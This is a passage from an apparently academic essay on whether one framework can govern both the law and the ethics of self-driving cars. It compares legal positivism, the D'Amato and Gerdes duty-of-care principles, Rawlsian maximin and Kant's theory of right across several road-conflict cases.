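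Hershovitz accepts that the marshals had no legal duty but thinks there were good reasons to talk as if they had one. People rely on a working theory that officials must enforce properly enacted statutes. Adding "unless they are morally repugnant" would make the theory more accurate, but might encourage officials to ignore any law they dislike. Similarly, he says, parents should regard their love for their children as unconditional, even if on reflection a child could become monstrous enough to lose it.

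This does more to explain why the mistake is useful than to explain away the facts. A marshal in 1850 would have needed his lawyer to tell him whether a court would punish him for refusing, and "you have no legal duty" would have been terrible advice. The lawyer could warn him of the risk without using the word "duty", but positivists can fairly ask why the ordinary word is wrong when everybody understands it.

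Other defenders of a link between law and morality concede less. In one variant that Greenberg describes, the law consists of the moral duties that institutions would have created under ideal conditions, such as full legitimacy. *There are No Easy Counterexamples to Legal Anti-positivism* argues that the problem comes from considering too narrow a range of moral facts, such as only what is morally best or justified. With a wider range, opponents of positivism can count as law any rule that positivists can. But the greater the number of unjust rules a theory counts as law, the less it helps a driver decide whether to obey them.

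The problem also arises with ordinary laws. Dindjer (2020) argues in *The New Legal Anti-Positivism* that the one-system view leads systematically to untenable conclusions about people's legal rights and obligations. Schaus describes the only coach of a children's football team, who arrives just before a match and finds only one parking space, under a "No parking" sign. Parking there may be the right thing to do, but the coach still seems to be breaking a legal duty. The main version of Greenberg's theory cannot account for this, because it counts only duties that people should fulfil all things considered.

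The obvious fix is to count duties that other duties can outweigh, and Greenberg keeps this as a fallback. Legal duties can then conflict with other moral duties. Hershovitz gives the example of a father who has promised to take his son to the cinema but has to take his sick mother to the doctor. He is right to take her, but he still owes his son an apology. On this version, Case A is a conflict within morality, because the company has some duty to keep its car in the lane and a much stronger one to spare the pedestrian.

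### A stop sign on an empty road

Watson uses a different driving example against the one-system view. A lawyer, late for court, is driving across a flat, open plain on a clear day and reaches a stop sign with no other car in sight. It seems sensible for the lawyer to think, "The law requires me to stop, but should I?" But if legal duties are moral duties, knowing that the law requires stopping already answers the question. One-system theorists can reply that the lawyer is relying on a rule of thumb about the law, or that the legal duty exists but is too weak to settle what the lawyer should do.

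It may not exist unless people have a general moral duty to obey the law. In a 1973 article, the American philosopher M. B. E. Smith proposed looking for that duty in acts that break the law but have nothing else wrong with them. The empty-road case is close to a pure example. Smith concluded that if there is any general duty to obey, it is trivial. Raz denied that there is a general duty even in a reasonably just society. The strong reason people have not to kill, for instance, does not depend on killing being illegal. According to a review of Dindjer's article in Jotwell, philosophers have found a general duty hard to defend even for democracies.

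One argument for stopping is that it helps drivers coordinate. Hershovitz points out that it is safest to drive at roughly the same speed as everyone else, and a posted limit helps people settle on one. Similarly, a stop sign lets drivers on the other road keep going if they trust that cross traffic will stop. On the empty plain there is nobody to coordinate with. But as with Tesla's rolling stops, that is true only if the driver hasn't missed someone, and a large fleet has many chances to miss someone. Suppose each of 4,500 self-driving cars reaches ten apparently empty junctions a day, and the software has overlooked another road user at one in 10,000 of them. The fleet would run four or five stop signs a day while someone was there.

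Fairness gives another reason to obey the law. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their own freedom under common rules, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. The lawyer on the plain benefits whenever other drivers stop, including at junctions where they would rather not. Smith replied that fairness requires obedience only where disobedience leaves somebody worse off, and here it leaves nobody worse off. One could still object if the lawyer claimed an exception that she would deny to others, but not if she would let every driver with an equally clear view do the same.

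Raz's test seems to favour stopping if drivers do better, over many junctions, by treating stop signs as binding than by judging each junction separately. To decide whether this junction is an exception, the driver would have to make the judgment that the sign was meant to replace. But some mistakes are obvious without reconsidering all the reasons. In Raz's example, if someone adds many whole numbers and one decimal fraction and gets a whole number, the answer is clearly wrong even without redoing the sum. A stop sign on a bare plain in full daylight might be a clear mistake of this kind, and Raz left open whether a legitimate authority's clear mistakes are binding.

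The lawyer seems to have little or no moral reason to stop, while the company has a good moral reason to make its fleet stop. The law is the same for both, but the lawyer is making one decision with a clear view, and the company is choosing a policy for thousands of junctions it has not seen.

### Which kind of single framework each view supports

On the one-system view, one moral theory could in principle ground both the duty to obey the centre line and the duty to spare the pedestrian, but the view does not supply that theory. Greenberg appeals to all the values that bear on a law, and people who accept his account can still disagree about how to rank or combine them. A consequentialist and a deontologist could both regard legal duties as moral duties and still disagree about where the car should go in Case B. They might also disagree about what the traffic code legally requires, which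 would be a problem for a company that needs one list of rules for its whole fleet.

On the two-system view, a framework needs an account of what the law is, a moral theory, and an account of when the law gives people moral reasons. One moral theory might supply both the moral duties and the reasons to obey the law, but it could not determine what the law is. Keeping the law separate from morality makes it easier to change the legal rules when a car crosses a border. It also makes it easier to record the swerve in Case A as a justified breach without implying that the rule never applied. One-system theorists can keep a similar record, but they have to distinguish the text of a rule from the duty it creates.

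A single formalism can represent law and morality on either view. On the two-system view, it can label each norm as legal or moral and state separately how much the legal norms matter. If Raz is right about exclusionary reasons, the formalism must also be able to disregard some considerations but not others, so it cannot simply add up considerations with fixed weights.

Neither view supports a single authority over both law and ethics. Greenberg holds that a legislature cannot create a legal duty just by enacting a text, because the text's effect depends on moral considerations the legislature does not control. Raz holds that a legislature may have authority over what people do, but that this doesn't make its decisions correct, so a driver can obey the centre line in Case C and still campaign for an exception. Anyone defending a single authority would have to argue that people should defer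 to public decisions even about what justice requires of them. Kant, who gave public law priority over private judgment, comes much closer to making that argument than Greenberg or Raz.

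## The social contract as a single framework

The most direct claim that one framework can cover both law and ethics comes from D'Amato and colleagues, who worked on their proposal at Ford and Stanford. They think traffic law, read broadly, already does. Ford has a policy of always following the law. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes, the Stanford member of the group, recalls that the project began by asking whether that policy applies to automated driving and when, if ever, a car may ethically break a traffic law.

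Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Traffic codes, court decisions and legal doctrines such as necessity together form a social contract for driving.
2. Legislatures and courts made this contract, so it embodies the ethical principles that society considers important on the road.
3. Under a social contract, people's only ethical duties are those that the law defines.
4. The central legal duty in driving is the duty of care owed to each road user.
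5. Therefore a car that meets its duty of care to everyone, and otherwise obeys the traffic code, satisfies both law and ethics.

If the argument works, it supplies one moral theory (the social contract), one authority (legislatures and courts) and one list of requirements for the planner. D'Amato and colleagues conclude that developers need neither new laws nor "endless philosophical debate".

### The four principles

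- Principle 0: The car must maintain "a strict duty of care to each road user". It may not breach the duty it owes to one person in order to resolve a conflict with another.
- Principle 1: The car must set aside specific provisions of the traffic code when (a) this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, (b) it cannot avoid the collision while obeying the traffic rules, (c) it predicts that following the code would cause greater harm, and (d) the action breaches no duty of care to another road user.
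- Principle 2A: Where traffic rules are explicit, the car must comply with them, unless Principle 1 applies.
- Principle 2B: Where traffic rules require interpretation or judgement, the car must plan manoeuvres that improve its own mobility or that of other road users, as long as these pose no unreasonable risk.

Principle 1 goes further than the necessity defence, which allows a driver to break a rule but doesn't require it. Principle 1's requirement presumably comes from the duty of care, which can oblige a driver to swerve.

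Principle 2A has a political purpose as well as a legal one. Human drivers often ignore a new speed limit, but if self-driving cars obey the traffic code strictly, a legislature can change how they drive by changing the code. Gerdes therefore rejects what some in the industry call naturalistic driving, in which a car speeds because the drivers around it are speeding.

### Three envelopes and an order of concessions

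D'Amato and colleagues make the principles usable by drawing three nested envelopes around the car. The outermost is the ride comfort envelope. When another road user enters it, the car may have to brake or steer in a way that passengers notice. The middle one is the duty-of-care envelope, the smallest distance to another road user that still counts as taking reasonable care. It can change with speed, weather, road surface and whether the other party is a pedestrian or a vehicle. The innermost is the collision envelope, which is nominally zero but may include a buffer for sensor error. If the planner predicts that something will enter the collision envelope, it treats a collision as imminent.

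In ordinary driving the planner looks for a path that respects the comfort and duty-of-care envelopes and the traffic code, and it gives up comfort first. If someone is about to come too close but no collision is likely, it may also accept a smaller gap to that person, whom D'Amato and colleagues call the imminent hazard, and then restore the gap within a reasonable time. It may not break the traffic code. When a collision is imminent, it works through four options in order:

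1. Avoid the collision, keep the duty-of-care distance from everyone, and obey the code.
2. Avoid the collision and obey the code, but give up the duty-of-care distance from the imminent hazard.
3. Avoid the collision by breaking the code, without bringing anyone else inside the duty-of-care envelope. The car must also expect to be obeying the code again, or to have reached a safe state, by the end of the planned path.
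4. If no path avoids the collision, brake and steer as hard as possible to lessen it, still without involving anyone else, and finish in a safe state.

This order can require a car to pass a pedestrian more closely than necessary. Suppose she stops just inside the lane, too late for the car to stop. The car can stay in its lane and pass 40 centimetres from her, or cross the solid line into an empty lane and pass at 1.5 metres. If the sensor buffer is 40 centimetres or less, no collision is imminent, so the planner must choose the closer pass. D'Amato and colleagues generally rank the duty of care above the traffic code, but here the code outranks the care owed to the pedestrian. They might reply that she created the danger, or that the necessity defence requires an imminent harm, but neither answer explains why 40 centimetres is better than 1.5 metres when the other lane is empty.

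### The three road cases

D'Amato and colleagues work through Cases A and B. If no path within the lane avoids the pedestrian in Case A, the first two options fail. The third lets the car cross the line, because the oncoming lane is empty and the car can return to its own lane in time. At 50 km/h, a ten-second plan covers about 140 metres, far more than the detour needs.

In Case B, the same swerve would bring the oncoming car inside the duty-of-care envelope. Only the fourth option remains, so the self-driving car brakes as hard as it can, steers within its lane if that helps, and may still hit the pedestrian.

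In Case C nobody is in danger, so Principle 1 doesn't apply and Principle 2A requires the car to wait behind the van. If the code had an exception for obstructions, Principle 2B would apply instead, and the developer could let either the software or a human decide whether the van counts as an obstruction.

The framework therefore produces a verdict in every case. An investigator can easily follow its record of which requirements the planner dropped and in what order. Whether the verdicts are ethically right depends on the framework's premises.

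### Whether legal duties are the only duties

The third premise is the weakest. D'Amato and colleagues cite an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* for it, but that entry describes two theories, and neither implies the premise. The political theory is that a government's legitimate authority must come from the consent of the governed, and the moral theory is that moral norms get their force from mutual agreement. People can agree on norms that no legislature has enacted, such as letting another driver merge in slow traffic.

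Contract theories are also usually used to test the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, their ultimate goal is to show that social rules, including legal ones, can be rationally justified. A legal rule might fail that test, but not if the contract simply consists of whatever the law says. In that case, calling the law a contract adds nothing.

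Some possible duties also seem to lie outside the law. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, considers a car that could accept a small risk to itself and its passengers to protect other people from an equal or greater one. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, imagines a self-driving car that could speed up and block a stray car heading for pedestrians on the pavement. Lawlor thinks it should not, because its passenger might be seriously injured or killed. But this reason does not apply to an empty self-driving taxi. American law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers, so the third premise implies that the taxi's owner has no ethical reason even to consider blocking the stray car, which is hard to believe.

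Lawlor reaches the same verdict as D'Amato and colleagues in Case B without the third premise. He also appeals to traffic law, but because he thinks it distributes responsibilities well, not "as a brute fact". Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but far fewer would have a car mount the pavement and kill one pedestrian to spare five who have run into the road. Lawlor explains the difference by arguing that the pavement is a safe space, where people are entitled to rely on cars not being steered at them. He extends this protection to people anywhere they are allowed to be, which covers those in the oncoming car in Case B.

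This is a better defence of the verdict, and it fills a gap in the original one. D'Amato and colleagues cite the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued in a 1985 article that saving more lives does not justify violating somebody's rights. But in the same article, Thomson accepted that a bystander may turn the trolley and kill one person to save five. Her view alone therefore doesn't show that a swerve in Case B would violate anyone's rights. Lawlor at least explains why a road might differ from a trolley track.

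### People who had no say

Few contract theorists require actual consent, which weakens the objection that children, tourists and disenfranchised prisoners have never agreed to a traffic code and that most voters have never been asked about one. According to *Contemporary Contractarian Moral Theory*, contract theorists share the view that norms are legitimate if the people they apply to could agree to them under appropriate conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractualism describes a version that looks for principles nobody could reasonably reject.

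A social contract based on hypothetical agreement can include a child, but it makes the second premise harder to defend. Passing a rule shows only that the legislature's members accepted it, so someone still has to check whether a child or a cyclist could accept each rule.

Principle 1 would probably pass. The Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, a British charity that supports transport research, reports that workshop participants wanted self-driving cars to always obey the road rules. But when survey respondents had to choose between a collision that causes injury and breaking the rules, they wanted the car to minimise harm. There was also broad support for protecting all road users equally.

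For Case B, Gerdes argues from fairness. Drivers who meet their own duties expect to travel safely, so a car should resolve a conflict with the person who created it "without bringing other people into it". This works well for an adult who takes a risk by crossing, but less well for a small child, or for the people in another of Lawlor's examples, who did nothing to create the conflict because a freak wind blew them off the pavement. The planner would treat them all the same way, since it doesn't check for fault, so its behaviour needs a justification that doesn't depend on fault. Lawlor's safe spaces provide one, because the people in the other lane may rely on their protection however the pedestrian came to be in the road.

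### When the law is unjust or silent

Suppose a legislature abolished drivers' duty of care to anyone crossing outside a marked crossing. On the third premise, a company whose car then hit such a person in Case A without trying to avoid her would have done nothing unethical. D'Amato and colleagues would surely want the car to swerve, and Principle 0 requires care for every road user. But Principle 0 would no longer describe that state's law, so its authority would have to come from something other than the law. Their advice to take bad rules to the regulator concerns rules that hinder mobility without improving safety, so it offers little help with a rule that exposes people to harm.

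Principle 0 is still partly an ethical choice. D'Amato and colleagues say that they use a strict interpretation of the duty of care, and that this simplifies the balance of harms in the necessity defence. They point out that nothing in the traffic code or in appeal decisions obliges a driver to consider the overall social impact of a crash. But that doesn't forbid drivers from comparing harms, and D'Amato and colleagues' ban on doing so comes from their view of individual rights.

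The law can also lack an answer. If two people step out at once and the car can avoid either but not both, both are imminent hazards, and the principles contain no rule for choosing between them. D'Amato and colleagues consider current law complete enough for planning requirements. Reed and colleagues argue instead that current traffic rules do not suit automated vehicles, though they also think it inappropriate to write new ones just for these vehicles. Mihály Héder, writing in the research magazine *ERCIM News*, keeps the idea of a contract but wants people to agree on new rules. That seems closer to what a contract is, since people can negotiate when a new situation arises.

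### A scrape or a death

The rule that any collision counts as harm is hardest to accept when the alternative collision would be minor. Suppose that in Case B the pedestrian will die if the car stays in its lane, but swerving would only scrape the side of the oncoming car and break a mirror. Condition (d) of Principle 1 still rules out the swerve. German criminal law, which compares the two harms, would probably justify it.

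The principles even rule out some swerves that would hit nobody. If the duty-of-care envelope beside the oncoming car is 50 centimetres wide and swerving would leave a gap of 30 centimetres, the planner must reject the swerve and hit the pedestrian.

Gerdes replies mainly that nobody can be sure how the other driver will react or what an impact will do, so comparing outcomes in an instant is "practically impossible". The oncoming driver, for example, might flinch and hit a tree. Gerdes also argues that a ban on involving others limits the crash to those already in it, and that people can trust a car that doesn't calculate whose injury matters less. He adds that a manufacturer whose car took one life to save five would probably face significant liability.

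These are good reasons to doubt fine calculations, such as whether a helmet would improve a cyclist's chance of survival. They are weaker here, because a planner that can predict a collision can usually tell a scrape between two slow cars from a head-on crash. Uncertainty about the scrape justifies a safety margin, but treating the scrape as equal to a death makes that margin very large.

Lawlor allows a little more, letting a car impose a negligible risk on people in safe spaces. He doesn't say where the threshold lies, but he considers a 1% chance of death far above it. In his example, a truck appears in front of a self-driving car with five passengers. Staying on course carries a 90% chance of a collision, in which each passenger would have a 40% chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 1.8. Swerving gives a pedestrian on the pavement a 1% chance of dying, or 0.01 expected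 deaths. Lawlor keeps the car on course, comparing the swerve to a doctor performing a procedure with a 1% risk of death on an unwilling patient to save five others. The comparison is not quite fair, because the patient has no part in the danger to the others, while everyone who uses a street already lives with small risks from other people's driving and benefits when others accept them too. Still, his exception for negligible risks would probably permit a low-speed scrape, which makes it more plausible than condition (d).

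### Who sets the envelopes

With a 25-centimetre envelope, the swerve that leaves 30 centimetres becomes permissible and the pedestrian lives. Somebody has to choose that number.

According to D'Amato and colleagues, the comfort envelope can reflect a brand's driving style, and the collision envelope depends on the sensors. The duty-of-care envelope depends on how sharply the car can manoeuvre, on the traffic code and on the reasonable expectations of other road users. They describe the duty-of-care envelope as objective, but "reasonable expectations" is a legal phrase that is very open to interpretation.

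*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, more openly presents its safe distances as an "interpretation" of the duty of care. It argues that driving becomes impossible if a car must allow for the worst that others might do. A useful interpretation has to let the car drive without blocking traffic.

The safe gap between cars depends heavily on the developer's assumptions. If two cars are travelling in a line at 50 km/h and the second starts braking half a second after the first, a gap of about 7 metres is enough when both brake at 7 metres per second squared. If the developer assumes instead that the first car might hit something and stop instantly, the second needs about 21 metres, and no statute specifies which assumption is reasonable.

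D'Amato and colleagues want courts to judge these programming choices by the standard they apply to human drivers. They also warn that too large an envelope leaves the car fewer escape routes, and note that the following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is considerably longer than the legal duty requires. But courts usually rule after a crash. Until then, the manufacturer, which is one party to the social contract, sets some of its most important terms. Gerdes says that Ford is already using the work to develop requirements, which he hopes others will adopt as best practice.

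### What people could agree to

The American philosopher John Rawls used the idea of a contract differently. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. He argued that they would follow the maximin rule, which makes the worst-off position as good as possible. Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) applies this rule to crashes. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each manoeuvre, then picks the manoeuvre whose lowest probability is highest. If manoeuvres tie, it compares their next-lowest probabilities and so on, choosing at random if they remain tied.

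With some made-up probabilities, and nobody in the self-driving car, the algorithm separates the two versions of Case B:

| Manoeuvre in Case B | Pedestrian survives | Oncoming driver survives | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Swerve into a head-on crash | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Swerve into a light scrape | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The car brakes if swerving would cause a head-on crash, and swerves if it would cause only a scrape. It also swerves in Case A. Case C is a problem because the calculation ignores delay. If passing the van adds any risk, the car waits indefinitely, and if the risks are equal, it chooses at random between waiting and passing.

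The calculation also omits the centre line and anyone's right to be left out of the crash. If the head-on crash were slightly less deadly than hitting the pedestrian, the car would drive into the oncoming driver.

Maximin can also favour the option likely to kill more people, as an example in Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) shows. A car can brake and hit four pedestrians, who would each have a 0.05 chance of surviving, or swerve into a wall, which would leave its passenger a 0.01 chance. Anyone who isn't in the collision has a 0.99 chance. Maximin favours braking because the lowest chance of survival is then 0.05 rather than 0.01, although the expected number of deaths is about 3.8 instead of about one. If the two low figures were swapped, the car would swerve. Because the algorithm protects whoever is most likely to die, people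 might also gain from being more vulnerable, though such dilemmas are probably too rare to make anyone stop wearing a helmet.

Leben answers that the verdict looks less strange from behind a thick veil, and that any moral rule gives counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. The first answer seems wrong in this example. A self-interested person with an equal chance of being any of the five would have about a 0.24 probability of surviving if the car brakes and 0.79 if it swerves, so it is hard to see why such a person would agree to braking. Leben's case for maximin in *Ethics for Robots* rests on treating moral theories as solutions to the problem of cooperation, but it is unclear why cooperators would accept those odds.

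*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a more recent planner that uses a milder form of maximin. It combines a maximin term with terms for average risk and equality, each with its own weight. This avoids the extreme verdicts, but it no longer guarantees protection for the worst off, because the other terms can outweigh the maximin term.

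Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, borrow a different idea from Rawls, that of public reason. Reasonable citizens hold incompatible moral doctrines, so a utilitarian rule for cars can't be legitimate just because utilitarians find it convincing. Brändle and Schmidt start instead with commitments that all reasonable citizens share, such as a right to mobility and a ban on imposing serious health risks on others. These commitments conflict, so people have to revise them, with none exempt, until together they form the most plausible system. Brändle and Schmidt don't rely on the veil of ignorance, because it is an open empirical question whether citizens in a given society accept it.

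Existing law is evidence of what people already share. Where they share little else, a society might apply the law for human drivers to self-driving cars. Brändle and Schmidt call this a "stopgap", but it is close to what D'Amato and colleagues propose as the full solution. Brändle and Schmidt object that legal terms are hard to turn into software, a problem the envelopes partly address. They add that reusing the law for human drivers wastes an opportunity, since a machine could follow better rules than any human can.

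The two approaches have opposite weaknesses. Brändle and Schmidt explain what would make a rule acceptable to a cyclist who never voted for it, and their method leaves room to call a law unjust. But they don't settle what the car should do in Case B. They mention, only as an example, a rule that the car must keep its course unless it can significantly reduce the risk to the worst-placed party, which would allow the scrape and probably forbid the head-on crash. They also accept that their process might lead to a justified ban on self-driving cars. D'Amato and colleagues provide requirements that an engineer can program this year. Their work would be more convincing as a detailed draft for public approval than as a report of what the public has already agreed to.

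### Care above civility

Gerdes has also connected the principles with virtue ethics. On this reading, a good driver has the virtue of civility, which means following the letter of the law, and the more important virtue of care for others. This fits Case A well, because a driver who killed someone to avoid crossing a painted line would show civility but not care for others.

The other cases fit less well. In Case C, care might include sparing a busload of people a pointless delay. If care ranks above civility, the car should then pass the van, but Principle 2A makes it wait. The reading works only if care means protecting people from collisions. In Case B, a caring driver would care about both the pedestrian and the oncoming driver, and would surely accept a broken mirror to save a life. Care therefore can't explain why Principle 0 forbids the scrape. The prohibition makes more sense if the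 people in the oncoming car have a right not to be drawn into someone else's emergency.

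## Kant's theory of right as a single framework

In Case B, the people in the oncoming car seem to have a right not to be drawn into someone else's emergency, and the pedestrian seems to have a right not to be run over. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant centered his theory of justice on who may decide when people disagree about such rights. In *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2022) applies that theory to self-driving cars and argues that engineers should first make a car respect people's enforceable rights, as public law defines them, and only then consult any ethical theory.

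### Duties of right and duties of virtue

Kant divides moral duties into duties of right, which others may enforce, and duties of virtue, which they may not. Motives matter only for duties of virtue. Someone who honours a contract because she fears a lawsuit has fully met her duty of right, while virtue would require her to honour it because that is what she owes. Helping others is a duty of virtue that requires people to care about others' welfare but largely lets them decide whom to help, when and how much.

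A machine can therefore comply with duties of right without having motives. Wright thinks this avoids a problem with trying to build ethical machines. A machine that cannot freely choose its principles can only imitate ethical action, and installing an ethical control system in a future machine that could choose them would violate its freedom.

The test for duties of right is the Universal Principle of Right. An action passes if it "can coexist with the freedom of every other" when the same laws bind everyone. Freedom here means not being subject to another person's choice, which is different from getting what one wants. Taking the last parking space disappoints other drivers but leaves them free to go elsewhere, while blocking them in takes away that freedom.

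Kant treats legal and ethical duties as parts of morality, so one theory covers both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, both have the same highest principle, the categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles they could will as universal laws. *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* (2026) reports that scholars still disagree about whether the Universal Principle of Right can be derived from the categorical imperative. If it can't, Kant's theory has two foundations, which weakens the claim that one moral theory grounds both law and ethics.

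### The priority of right

The Universal Principle of Right is too abstract to settle who goes first at a junction. Suppose two drivers reach an unmarked crossroads and each sincerely believes that she has the right of way. Kant thinks that reason alone can't settle every dispute of this kind, and because the drivers are equals, neither has to accept the other's opinion. If the more aggressive driver simply goes, the other becomes subject to her choice. Even perfectly ethical people could disagree about their rights in this way.

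The two drivers need a legislature to make a rule, officials to enforce it and courts to apply it. Kant thinks such a rule can bind both without wronging either because it comes from a "united will", in which everybody decides the same thing for everybody, including themselves.

Wright derives the priority of right from this argument. Where public authority has settled a disputed right, its decision takes precedence over anyone's private ethical judgement. A person who overrides the decision because she is sure she knows better makes her own opinion law for everyone else. Kant says such a person does wrong "in the highest degree".

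Kant's basis for authority differs from Raz's, which depends on whether people would act better by following the directive. On Kant's view, a manufacturer does not gain authority over the centre line by having sensors that detect more than the highway engineers saw. Kant's theory also differs from the social contract of D'Amato and colleagues, in which the law defines all of people's ethical duties. Kant recognises duties outside the law, but a settled right overrides them when they conflict.

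### Footbridge and Driver

Wright tests the priority of right on the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the version called Driver, you are driving a trolley whose brakes have failed. It will kill five people on the track ahead unless you turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, a later variation by Judith Jarvis Thomson, you are on a bridge above the track, and the only way to save the five is to push a large man off the bridge so that his body stops the trolley. About 90% of people would turn the trolley in Driver, and about 90% would refuse to push the man in Footbridge.

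The problem is to explain the difference, since one person dies to save five in both cases. Foot answered that duties not to harm people outweigh duties to help them. Pushing the man breaks a duty not to kill in order to fulfil a duty to help. But the driver will break a duty not to kill whatever she does, so she should kill as few people as possible.

Wright finds this roughly correct but thinks it leaves out why duties not to harm come first. In her account, the duty not to push the man is a duty of right, and the duty to save the five is a duty of virtue. Public law already forbids forcing a person to die to help others, and she thinks any legitimate legal system would probably have to include this right not to be sacrificed. Someone who believes that pushing the man would be ethical must still respect that right.

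In Driver, duties of right apply on both sides. Wright uses a road example to answer the objection that a driver who stays on course does nothing, and so merely fails to save the five. If five people are stranded in your lane and you could safely change lanes, carrying on and killing them would breach your legal duty to drive safely. The trolley driver owes the same duty to the people ahead of her. Because both duties are legal, the priority of right can't decide between them.

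### Why enforceable law must be consistent

Kant denied that duties could conflict, but Wright thinks real laws plainly do. In an example she takes from two legal theorists, one rule requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another forbids stopping in front of military bases. If an agency puts a stop sign in front of a base, a driver who arrives there breaks the law whether or not she stops.

Wright therefore requires lawmakers to make the law consistent but doesn't assume that it already is. Nobody could agree to be punished whichever way she acted, so enforcing either rule against this driver would be arbitrary, and the authorities have to revise the rules. Wright compares several formal logics by whether they can represent such a contradiction and still require someone to remove it.

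The same reasoning applies to Driver. No one can rightfully enforce either duty while the two conflict, and a legislature or court has to decide which one holds. Jurisdictions may decide differently, just as some American states deny compensation to people whose own negligence contributed to their injuries while others don't. The decision needs a rational public justification, but in a true dilemma there is no decisive reason for either answer.

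If a legislature decides that the driver must turn, the person on the side track no longer has a right that the driver stay on course. On this view, that person's death would be a terrible loss but would not violate their rights. This is hard to accept, but the alternative is to say that the driver wrongs someone whatever she does.

### The three road cases

In Case A, one legal duty requires the car to stay in its lane and another requires it to take care not to hit the pedestrian. Many legal systems have settled this conflict through the necessity defence or a general ban on causing danger, so the car may cross the line. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, an earlier version of Wright's paper, explains that Kant would have rejected a general defence of choosing the lesser evil, because he thought it wrong to kill an innocent person even to save one's own life. That reason doesn't apply in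 Case A, because the car kills nobody by using an empty lane.

In Case B, the verdict depends on the country. German criminal law forbids shifting a deadly danger onto uninvolved people, so in Germany the car brakes in its lane, and a consequentialist engineer has to accept that. Where no legislature or court has decided, Case B resembles Driver, and the framework gives no verdict until someone with authority decides.

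In Case C, the car waits, because the traffic code has settled who may use the oncoming lane and sparing passengers a delay is not an enforceable duty. This is slightly odd, since driving round the van seems compatible with everyone's freedom when nobody else is using that lane. The company can still argue publicly that the code should contain an exception.

The framework works well across jurisdictions, because Kant allows that different bodies of law can each be legitimate. It also suggests a record that would be useful to investigators, showing which duties the software identified, whether the law had ranked them and, if not, what the company did.

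### Schmidt's stricter reading

Kantians disagree about whether someone should divert a trolley from five people towards one. In *Kantian Trolleyology*, Kahn (2024) reviews six Kantian approaches to such cases. Paul Guyer thinks diverting the trolley is obligatory, because respect for humanity may require saving as many people as possible. Elke Schmidt and James Mahon think Kant's ethics forbids it.

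Schmidt applies her reading to self-driving cars in a chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Schönecker, 2022). She relies on Kant's distinction between narrow duties, which leave no latitude, and wide duties, which do. Not killing innocent people is a narrow duty, and saving them is a wide one. It is therefore wrong to turn the trolley, and wrong to program a car to steer round a group of people if it will then hit a smaller group or a single person.

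Unlike Wright, Schmidt denies that a trolley driver who stays on course kills the five in a morally relevant sense. She compares the driver to a careful motorist who cannot avoid hitting a boy who suddenly cycles into the road. The trolley driver can turn, but only by killing someone, so the driver has no permissible alternative either.

Schmidt thinks the number of people at stake doesn't matter, because every person has a dignity that can't be added up or traded. Even in a rescue where a boat can reach either five drowning people or ten, she thinks Kant would allow the captain to save the five.

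In Case B, Schmidt's car would brake whenever swerving would kill someone in the oncoming car, however many pedestrians were in front of it. Case A is more awkward for her because the ban on crossing the line looks like a narrow duty and saving the pedestrian like a wide one. The car should therefore apparently stay in its lane and hit the pedestrian. In a footnote, Schmidt says Kant would not allow even minor crimes for the sake of a good result.

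Schmidt could escape this conclusion by treating the duty to avoid the pedestrian as a narrow legal duty, as Wright does. But then the trolley driver would seem to owe the same duty to the five people ahead of her, which would undermine Schmidt's explanation of why the driver may not turn. Wright's account of the driver's duties fits road traffic better, because the law requires drivers to avoid people in front of them.

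Kahn raises a more general objection. Schmidt admits that turning the trolley doesn't use the person on the side track merely as a means. On Kahn's reading, narrow duties come from Kant's ban on using people merely as means, so it is unclear why turning the trolley would breach one. Kahn also imagines that the person at the switch put the five people on the track and set the trolley going, and doubts that the distinction between narrow and wide duties would help much in that case. A speeding car is in a similar position when someone steps out in front of it. Schmidt's comparison with the careful motorist can't excuse that car, since she assumes the motorist wasn't speeding.

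### Dilemmas that no law has settled

Wright recommends minimising rights violations as a "fallback ethical principle" until a public authority decides a case like Driver. She also says that the driver's moral intuition falls back on minimising harm, which is a different principle. If the car in Case B can avoid killing the pedestrian by scraping the oncoming car, it violates one person's rights either way, so minimising violations favours neither option. Minimising harm favours the scrape, because a death is a far greater harm.

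Wright also sees a deeper difficulty in that justice normally forbids violating one person's rights for a greater good, and avoiding five violations may be just another greater good. The person who dies can complain of being wronged in either case. Formally, her fallback is consistent with the priority of right, because it applies only where no law applies. But it lets a private company use an ethical principle that reasonable people reject to decide who will die, and preventing that was the reason for insisting on public authority.

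The fallback is easier to defend as a temporary measure. A company that accepted Wright's argument would presumably publish the principle it was using and ask a regulator to confirm or replace it.

*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* instead looks to existing liability law. In its example, five people are illegally crossing a motorway, and a car can avoid them only by killing a motorcyclist in the next lane. As in Casey's example of the teenagers, the car will swerve under strict liability and drive on under contributory negligence. The paper treats both results as legitimate, since each state may enforce its own rule. This gives the rules too much authority, because they determine who pays after a crash. A legislature can deny careless pedestrians compensation without deciding that cars should kill five of them.

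Kirchmair wants legislators to decide the question directly. Drivers react in a fraction of a second, and courts then judge what an individual did. German criminal lawyers have discussed cases like Driver since 1915, but they have asked whether to punish the driver. Programming a car, however, is a calm decision made in advance for everyone on the road. Kirchmair also argues that European states must regulate it because the European Convention on Human Rights obliges them to protect life.

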